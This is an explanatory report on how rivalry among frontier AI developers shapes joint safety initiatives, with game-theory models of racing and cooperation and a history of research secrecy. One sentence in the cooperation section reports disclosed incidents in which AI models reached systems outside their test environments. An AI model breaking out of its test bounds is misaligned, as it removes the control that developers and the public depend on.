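# How competition among large AI developers shapes joint norms and who sets them

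## The companies, the norms and the main joint efforts since 2016

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but since 2016 they have also met repeatedly to agree on how to behave. Some of the agreements are promises that executives made at summits, some come from industry bodies with members and a budget, and others are technical specifications. Governments convene many of these efforts, but the companies often help write the agreements and are under almost no obligation to keep them.

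Competition could push developers towards higher shared norms, lower ones, or norms that suit whoever writes them, and there is a case for each. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI says it paused the training of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. This suggests that rivals should want common rules, because a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful. But the same facts equally support the view that competition lowers norms. If caution loses a developer market share and no common rule exists, each developer has a reason to be a little less cautious than it would like.

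The suspicion that norms favour their writers comes mostly from companies that don't help write them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller and open-source developers worry that safety rules worked out among a few dominant firms will entrench those firms' products. In practice, a company's sincere wish for stricter norms is hard to separate from its interest in writing them, and the same document can express both. OpenAI, for example, asks for shared limits on capability and also proposes the measure to use, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

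### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to their models. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges fees to software makers, while Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, which businesses and programmers use heavily. Neither company has an older business to support it through a long delay. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

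Most of the other developers belong to companies with a larger business than AI. Google sells advertising and cloud computing, and its research arm, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. For years it gave away its Llama models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, with AI assistants built into both. Amazon runs an online shop and a very large cloud business. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX, which sells rocket launches and satellite internet access.

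Apple, which sells phones and computers, has tended to join common efforts late or not at all. In December 2026, however, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*. Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these companies train their models, so a general slowdown would cut its sales regardless of which developer was ahead.

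These rivals also depend on one another. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Nolan notes that Amazon's cloud arm, Google and Nvidia have deals to supply Anthropic with computing power. When such companies agree on a norm, the parties may include a developer, its shareholder and its supplier.

The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba, which sells online retail and cloud services; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Zhipu AI, which sells models to businesses and public bodies. All four charge for access to their models and also release many of them with open weights. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, defends open release by arguing that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. That position also suits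 the Chinese companies commercially, because a norm against releasing the weights of powerful models would take away one of the main ways they win users abroad, while it would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What counts as a norm, and the forms it takes

A norm is a shared expectation about how developers should behave, whether or not anyone writes it down or enforces it. A standard is a norm precise enough that someone can check whether a developer meets it. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with several AI companies in December 2026, include a norm that is too vague to be a standard. As reproduced in The National, it reads, "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." The sentence doesn't define "proportionate", so nobody could use it to tell whether a given company had complied. The companies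 behind the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An outsider can check whether they meet that deadline, but meeting it wouldn't show how good the auditor is.

A joint initiative is any body, pledge or agreement in which competing developers adopt norms together. Such norms reach developers in four main forms.

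- A membership body admits companies and keeps working after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is one. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and must help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.
- A signed pledge may need no organisation at all. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, as FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* reports. Each company defines its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others.
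- A technical standard specifies a format or procedure in enough detail for engineers to build to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes one for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or video, and a program can verify the record.
- One company may publish a policy that others copy. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind brought out safety frameworks of their own within a year.

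Companies can copy each other's frameworks without meeting or signing anything, so copying alone is not strictly a joint initiative. Publishing frameworks became one in Seoul, when rival companies promised each other that they would all do it.

### Drafting, admitting and judging

Saying that a company "sets norms" can mean that it drafts the text, decides who takes part, or judges whether anyone complies. One party may hold all three powers, but they are often split among several, and it matters which power a critic has in mind.

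The government held most of the power in the voluntary review of new models that the Trump administration presented to companies in August 2026. Nolan reports that officials spent two months developing the framework after a presidential order in June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies came to the White House to hear about it, but a person familiar with the meeting said that only a handful were in the briefing room for the discussion of the framework itself. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered". A developer can then hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and people from several parts of the administration examine it.

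The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so even a company that wrote none of the text benefited from being present, because it knows the rules while absent rivals have to guess. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the review, and the effect of this on competition is uncertain. Some observers think the omission helps companies that are catching up, since they face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that it will hurt them, because customers will drift towards closed models that seem to have government approval.

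The White House accord of the following month divided the drafting and judging differently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies also kept much of the judging. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company engages its own external auditor or evaluator, and the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

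The heads of the laboratories also disagree most about who should do the judging. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. The laboratories would pay for it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared the aim but wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. According to the news site Axios, as quoted by TechCentral, the laboratory chiefs now differ "mainly on who holds the authority".

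Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers. FINRA can write its own rules, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up the idea in September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised the more basic objection that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone. An independent board of judges would not fully answer this objection, because it concerns who writes the rules.

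### The main joint efforts

Large developers have had a part in at least twelve such efforts since 2016.

| Date | Initiative | Convener | Large developers in at the start | Large developers out at the start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | The founding companies | Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft; Apple from January 2017 | OpenAI, Chinese developers | None |
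| February 2021 | C2PA | Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI (all joined in 2024) | No legal force; software can verify the records |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Biden administration | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Apple, Nvidia, xAI, Chinese developers | None |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | The founding companies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon and Meta (joined May 2024), Apple, Nvidia, xAI, Chinese developers | Admission criteria only |
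| December 2023 | AI Alliance, for open AI development | IBM and Meta | Meta, IBM | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korean governments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | Apple, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta, Chinese developers | Voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it allows fines |
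| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No mention of Apple, Nvidia, xAI or Chinese developers in The Asia Group's list | None |
| August 2026 | Pre-release review of frontier models | Trump administration | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Chinese developers; open-weight models apparently outside its scope | Voluntary; text unpublished |
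| September 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a plan, not yet a body) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | The same three | All others | None yet |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Chinese developers | No legal force |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | No mention of Apple, Meta or xAI in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) | None |

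Formal participation is only a rough guide to influence. Apple joined the Partnership on AI four months late but had already contributed to its founding memorandum and tenets, according to TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. Amodei, then at OpenAI, took an independent seat on the Partnership's first board although OpenAI was not a founding company. Ten years later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting that produced the accord but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies helped to draft the Buckingham Palace principles of December, but none has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

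The number of signatories also doesn't show how much the companies promised. Most of the large American developers signed the New Delhi commitments, but The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes these as covering the measurement of AI's economic use and the testing of models across languages and cultures. They require far less of a developer than the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model.

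The EU code is the only one of the twelve backed by a statute that allows fines. For the others, the pressure to comply comes from reputation, from governments that might legislate and from other signatories. Scribner and colleagues report that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. CNA reports that administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December 2026 and set dates, under which each company will aim to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

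## When rivals gain from binding themselves

Eleven of the twelve joint efforts since 2016 carried no fine for developers that ignored them. Companies took part because they expected to be better off joining, and how much a company gains from a shared norm depends on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, helps work out when rivals will restrain themselves and when each will leave restraint to others.

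### A game of joining

Suppose six companies must each decide whether to join a safety initiative. Joining lowers a company's payoff by 4, because members run extra tests and delay some releases. Each member makes a serious accident less likely, which adds 1 to the payoff of every company, member or not. Each member also gets a private gain, g.

Joining changes a company's payoff by 1 + g − 4, whatever the others do. With g = 0, the change is −3, so no company joins and each gets 0. But if all six joined, each would receive 6 and lose 4, for a net payoff of 2. They would all prefer that outcome, but no company can bring it about alone.

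With g = 4, joining raises a company's payoff by 1, so all six join. Suppose instead that g is 4 for five companies but only 1 for the sixth, perhaps because its customers ignore safety pledges. The sixth company gets 5 from the others' membership if it stays out, but only 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 if it joins, so it stays out. A company that doesn't join an initiative may therefore still think it is worthwhile, because it can get most of the benefit without joining.

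The lower accident risk in this game is a public good, because nobody can exclude outsiders from it and one company's benefit does not reduce another's. A club good is something that members share but can withhold from outsiders, such as early warning of a dangerous capability that one of them has found. An initiative that produces only public goods will struggle to attract members, so its organisers have a reason to add club goods.

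In practice, g has several sources. Some researchers prefer to work for a company with safety commitments. Members may also get to help draft the standards. The companies behind the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and a company in those meetings can argue for the tests it already runs.

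Reputation is a less certain gain. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. But that confidence counts towards g only if people distinguish the signatories from other companies. If the accord reassures people about AI in general, it also helps Microsoft, which stayed out, and Amazon, whose founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

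Companies can also change the game by making their promises conditional. Suppose g is 0 again, but the pledge takes effect only if all six companies sign. Refusing now leaves a company with 0, while signing gives it 2 if the others sign too. But this gives the least willing company a veto. If one company has to give up 7 to join, it refuses and the pledge fails.

### The race to build AI first

The joining game takes as given how much caution sets a developer back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution rivals would choose if it slowed them down. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes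 a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 brings a 30% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, capabilities vary widely and a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

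When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, one of n teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ if it lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full safety. With μ at 2 and e at 1, five teams face a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 20%.

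The formulas for the other cases show what happens when teams learn more. These are the chances of disaster with μ at 2 and e at 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a team leading by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because being more cautious would tempt the second team to overtake it.

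Neither result holds in every case. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

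The model's results depend heavily on assumptions that the AI market only partly meets. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, whereas real developers keep releasing new AI systems to customers who can switch. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that no customer or court punishes a careless winner. Teams choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's choice, and they cannot sign an agreement. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why rivals might need an agreement than for predicting whether they will reach one.

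### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe what would make an agreement easier in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their game, a company cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety and defects if it doesn't. It can still compete as hard as it likes on everything else.

Call a company's payoff a if both companies cooperate and d if both defect. It gets b if it cooperates alone and c if it defects while the other cooperates. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

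p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Rivals are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a larger p), gain more from cooperating together (a larger a), lose less if the other doesn't reciprocate (a larger b), gain less by defecting (a smaller c) and lose more if they both defect (a smaller d).

Trust alone may not be enough to make a company cooperate. Suppose it gets 4 if both it and its rival cooperate, 0 if only it cooperates, 5 if only it defects, and 1 if both defect. The company then does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for defecting alone falls to 3, the company should cooperate whenever the probability that its rival will cooperate is above one half. If the payoff for cooperating alone also rises to 0.5, a probability above one third is enough. In both of these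 cases the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic meet some of the five conditions better than others. They have some grounds for trust. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. But Amodei also said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Each company may believe the other means well but doubt that it could tell whether the other had slowed down.

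The companies also benefit if both spend longer on testing, because neither loses customers to the other and both lower the risk of a disaster that would hurt them.

Slowing down alone is riskier for some developers than for others. Google's other businesses could support it during a delay, and through its stake in Anthropic it would get back a little of any business it lost to that company. Anthropic has no such protection, so it has more to lose.

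The advantage from defecting is probably the biggest obstacle to cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest between close front-runners, since a small gain in speed can change who leads. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis described the laboratories' position as a prisoners' dilemma in which "a defector has some advantage", and he wanted some form of government involvement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise argues that the most stable treaty between states is the one under which the first defector gains the least.

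The risk that AI developers face from each other's accidents has become easier to see. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The accord that followed says companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems, and Google signed it although it was not one of the three. That would make sense if Google expected one company's accident to bring suspicion or regulation on all of them.

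Together, the conditions suggest that Google DeepMind and Anthropic could agree on testing more easily than on speed. A shared test burdens both companies somewhat but has little effect on who is ahead, whereas a delay could change who leads.

An agreement that both rivals want can still stall over its terms. *GT-HarmBench* also likens standard-setting to the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different version. The dispute between Hassabis and Amodei looks much like this, since both want new models tested before release but disagree over who should judge them.

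Real companies have more choices than this game allows. A developer can keep part of a promise, and if the promise is vague, it may be unclear whether the developer has broken it. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a defector next time, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

### When customers, staff and insurers reward safety

Competition doesn't have to reduce safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. If buyers of AI reward safety in the same way, precautions help a company compete instead of holding it back, and rivals have a reason to outdo one another on safety.

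For that to work, customers need a measure of a model's safety that they can see before they buy and compare across companies. Otherwise a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one. The White House accord does little to help because it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

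Employees can see much more than customers, at least within their own company. But they can reward safety only if they also know how rival employers behave, and if enough of them act on it when they choose a job. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on slowing frontier development. Signing is easier than resigning, so the number doesn't show how many would change employers over safety.

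Insurers would need records of which practices lead to which losses, and the losses would have to be small enough to cover. The worst AI accidents might meet neither condition, since they would have few precedents and could cost more than any insurer could pay.

Visibility would help only partly, because buyers care most about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it has less reason to pay for safeguards that stop strangers from using the same model to attack someone else. Microsoft faced this problem with facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than they earned it. In 2018 Microsoft called for regulation requiring all companies to invest in them.

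### Models of speed, secrecy and trust from 2025 and 2026

A careful developer can slow down on its own even if customers don't reward caution enough, but Gan estimates that this might achieve little. In Gan's model, three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. A head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

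In Gan's baseline, each laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research. The laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

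The gap arises because a laboratory keeps the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger. In equilibrium, it will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. In the baseline, the threshold is 8.3% a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. Laboratories that acted together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

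These figures are illustrative, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

Gan's model has discouraging implications for the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk in the model would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because the laboratories would use part of the added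 safety to go faster.

Adding competitors makes matters worse in these newer models too. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to artificial general intelligence and finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more of them shifts money from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Gan finds a way to remove the incentive to race without reducing the number of developers. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the jointly best pace. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they would have a weaker effect.

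Companies might slow down without a binding rule if the danger to their own profits were large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and v the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds, (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α.

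With α at 2, β at 1 and v at one half, the thresholds for the hazard rate are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Above 1, the safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This small loss is enough to keep both companies racing, although both would prefer to slow down.

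Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy than Armstrong and colleagues. In the middle range, cooperation collapses if companies can hide new models for too long before deploying them, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. An outside evaluator with access to internal models could shorten that delay. The two results are compatible because companies that know a rival is close are tempted to cut corners if they make a single choice, but can use that knowledge to punish cheating if they can keep responding.

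*Racing to Ruin* considers companies that decide when to stop development for good and suspect that a rival may never stop. If trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait until it sees the other stop, which can undo an agreement to stop early. Even faster detection restores the agreement. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster occurs.

Experiments have so far added little evidence about companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play a race game in which a safe move advances a company by 1, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 but raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned. The models followed more extreme policies than human players did. This would matter if AI agents ever bargained on behalf of developers, but in the game only the company that took the risk bears the loss, whereas a catastrophe would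 also hurt its rivals.

### Who should join, stay out or want strict rules

Most of these models treat rivals as identical, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes two symmetric players. Real companies differ in how much a norm would burden them and what they would gain by joining. The joining game suggests that undemanding pledges should attract almost every company, while demanding ones should attract companies that already do most of what the text requires or that gain something specific by signing, such as influence over the next draft. If many companies signed a demanding pledge with no visible private gain, that would count against the model.

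The companies most likely to stay out of a joint norm are those that would benefit from it without joining and that sell something it would restrict. Open-weight developers would probably not join a limit on releasing model weights, however much they worry about accidents. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, would have much less reason to sign a limit on training that reduced its chip sales.

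Companies that want to be careful but lose business to less careful rivals are likely to support strict rules. So are companies that already comply and see a chance to raise their rivals' costs. Both will praise the same rule, so a better test of a company's motives than its speeches is whether it still supports the rule when complying would cost it as much as it would cost its competitors.

The leading developer has reason to prefer limits that slow everyone equally, since these preserve its lead, while a company in second place is likely to hold out for terms that let it catch up. Rivals will therefore probably find it easier to agree on tests, audits and incident reports than on how fast to develop AI. When they do promise something that could set them back, they are likely to make the promise depend on what their competitors do.

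## Competition for researchers and scientific standing

One way a joint norm can benefit a developer is by helping it recruit researchers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals hire them from one another. Many learned their trade in universities, where a scientist's standing depends on published work. Developers therefore have a reason to let researchers publish, and perhaps also to join the bodies that other respected laboratories belong to. Apple's change of course in 2016 is an early example of both.

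### Apple opens up

Until December 2016 Apple forbade its AI researchers to publish. They could attend conferences, but gave no talks about Apple's work and named their employer only when asked, as Shead described in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might*. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that Apple's people were "completely out of the loop".

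Facebook's AI laboratory required its researchers to publish. Its director, Yann LeCun, explained in London in November 2016 that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact", and that an employer that won't let scientists tell anyone what they are doing will "basically ruin their career". LeCun was partly trying to recruit, since he was competing with Apple for the same people.

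Apple did not take part when five of its competitors launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016, as Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. In October Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. In December Salakhutdinov told a conference in Barcelona that Apple's researchers could now publish, 9to5Mac reported. The first paper, on image recognition, followed two weeks later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Set to Join Microsoft, Google, and Facebook in AI Research Group*. On 27 January 2017 Apple joined the Partnership, and Tom Gruber, who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri, joined its board.

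The order of events suggests that Apple joined the Partnership on AI to recruit. Hess, in *Apple Just Got Involved in the Partnership on A.I. So What?*, adopts this explanation from the Forbes reporter Aaron Tilley, who wrote that secrecy had hurt Apple's hiring while Amazon and Google pulled ahead in voice assistants. The Partnership also planned to publish research under an open licence, so a company that banned publication would have been an awkward member.

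The other explanation is that Apple was busy, though this explains the delay better than the decision to join. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described Apple as "enthusiastic about the effort" at the launch, although the article quoting him was headlined *Apple refused to join Google and Facebook's new AI club*. An Apple representative told TechNewsWorld that the company hadn't been able to formalise its membership in time. Apple began selling the iPhone 7 that month, so product launches could well have delayed the paperwork. But Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reports that the founders invited Apple from the outset and that it declined at first.

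The evidence that recruitment was a motive is much stronger for Apple's decision to publish research than for its decision to join the Partnership. Fortune (2016) describes the end of the publishing ban as a response to the damage that secrecy had done, including to hiring. Nobody has produced similar evidence about the Partnership. Apple was already working with the founders before Salakhutdinov arrived, so its interest in the group did not begin with the new research policy. Gruber's public statement mentioned customers and privacy but not hiring. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, points to another motive, which is that all the members stood to gain from countering negative public attitudes to AI. Since Apple had already helped with the founding documents, formal membership mainly added a board seat and publicity. The publicity would have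 helped with both recruiting and reassuring the public.

Apple's openness also had limits. Fortune (2017) noted that when Apple launched an online research journal in July 2017, the first article was a rewritten version of an earlier paper with the researchers' names removed. An anonymous article does little for a researcher's career, though it may help Apple's reputation.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

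Researchers' job prospects depend partly on what people outside their company know about their work. Publishing makes that work visible, so researchers lose this benefit if their employer forbids it. They can ask for more money to make up for the loss, or go to an employer that allows publication. That employer can then hire the same person for less, and its rivals have to match its openness or pay more.

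Membership of a joint body probably has a weaker effect, because it adds nothing directly to most researchers' publication records. It may persuade a recruit that the company takes safety seriously, and it lets some staff work on shared standards with people at other laboratories. No study has measured how many AI researchers choose an employer because it belongs to such a body.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), the economist Scott Stern tested the claim about publishing. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and collected the terms of their job offers. Many had more than one offer, so he could compare the salaries offered to the same person and avoid the differences between candidates that would distort an ordinary comparison.

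Comparing salaries at open and secretive firms can hide how much pay researchers give up to publish, because open firms may attract better scientists, who earn more anywhere. In an invented example, an open firm offers a stronger researcher $90,000 and a weaker one $60,000, while a secretive firm offers them $100,000 and $70,000. Each would give up $10,000 by working at the open firm. If the stronger researcher chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher salary, the open firm pays $90,000 and the secretive firm pays $70,000, so someone comparing only those two salaries could wrongly conclude that openness comes with higher pay.

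Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person and found that those with more scope for science came with lower pay. This held even when Stern left out university offers, so low academic pay doesn't fully explain it. The result disappeared when the analysis didn't account for who received each offer, as one would expect if the better scientists were going to the more open firms.

The study supports LeCun's claim that scientists treat publishing as part of what they earn. But its subjects were biologists in the 1990s, and those who accepted a modest pay cut then might not turn down the sums that AI companies now offer. The finding also suggests that competition for staff may not keep research open, because an employer can pay researchers what publishing is worth to them and keep the work secret.

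### Secrecy returns, with higher pay

OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from the model's technical report, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic had also limited what it published. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

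Google DeepMind, long the most academic of the large laboratories, later restricted publication too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. A former researcher made a complaint about careers similar to LeCun's about Apple. The newspaper also reported that the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation, although a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

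Even LeCun's own laboratory became less open. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta, formerly Facebook, now required an extra review before its researchers could publish. Smith (2025) reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that by November LeCun was planning to leave and start a company. Meta had also reorganised its AI work around a new group that year, so the publishing rules were at most one of several reasons for his plan to leave.

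The need to recruit had pushed Apple towards openness, but it didn't prevent any of this. One likely reason is that researchers had fewer open alternatives. In 2016, a researcher who disliked Apple's secrecy could go to Google or Facebook. Once the leading laboratories all kept their best methods secret, a researcher who wanted to work on the most capable models could gain little openness by moving, so each laboratory lost less by being secretive. Universities still allowed publication but seldom had the computing power. The secrets had also become more valuable, because a training method could now help a rival win paying customers within months.

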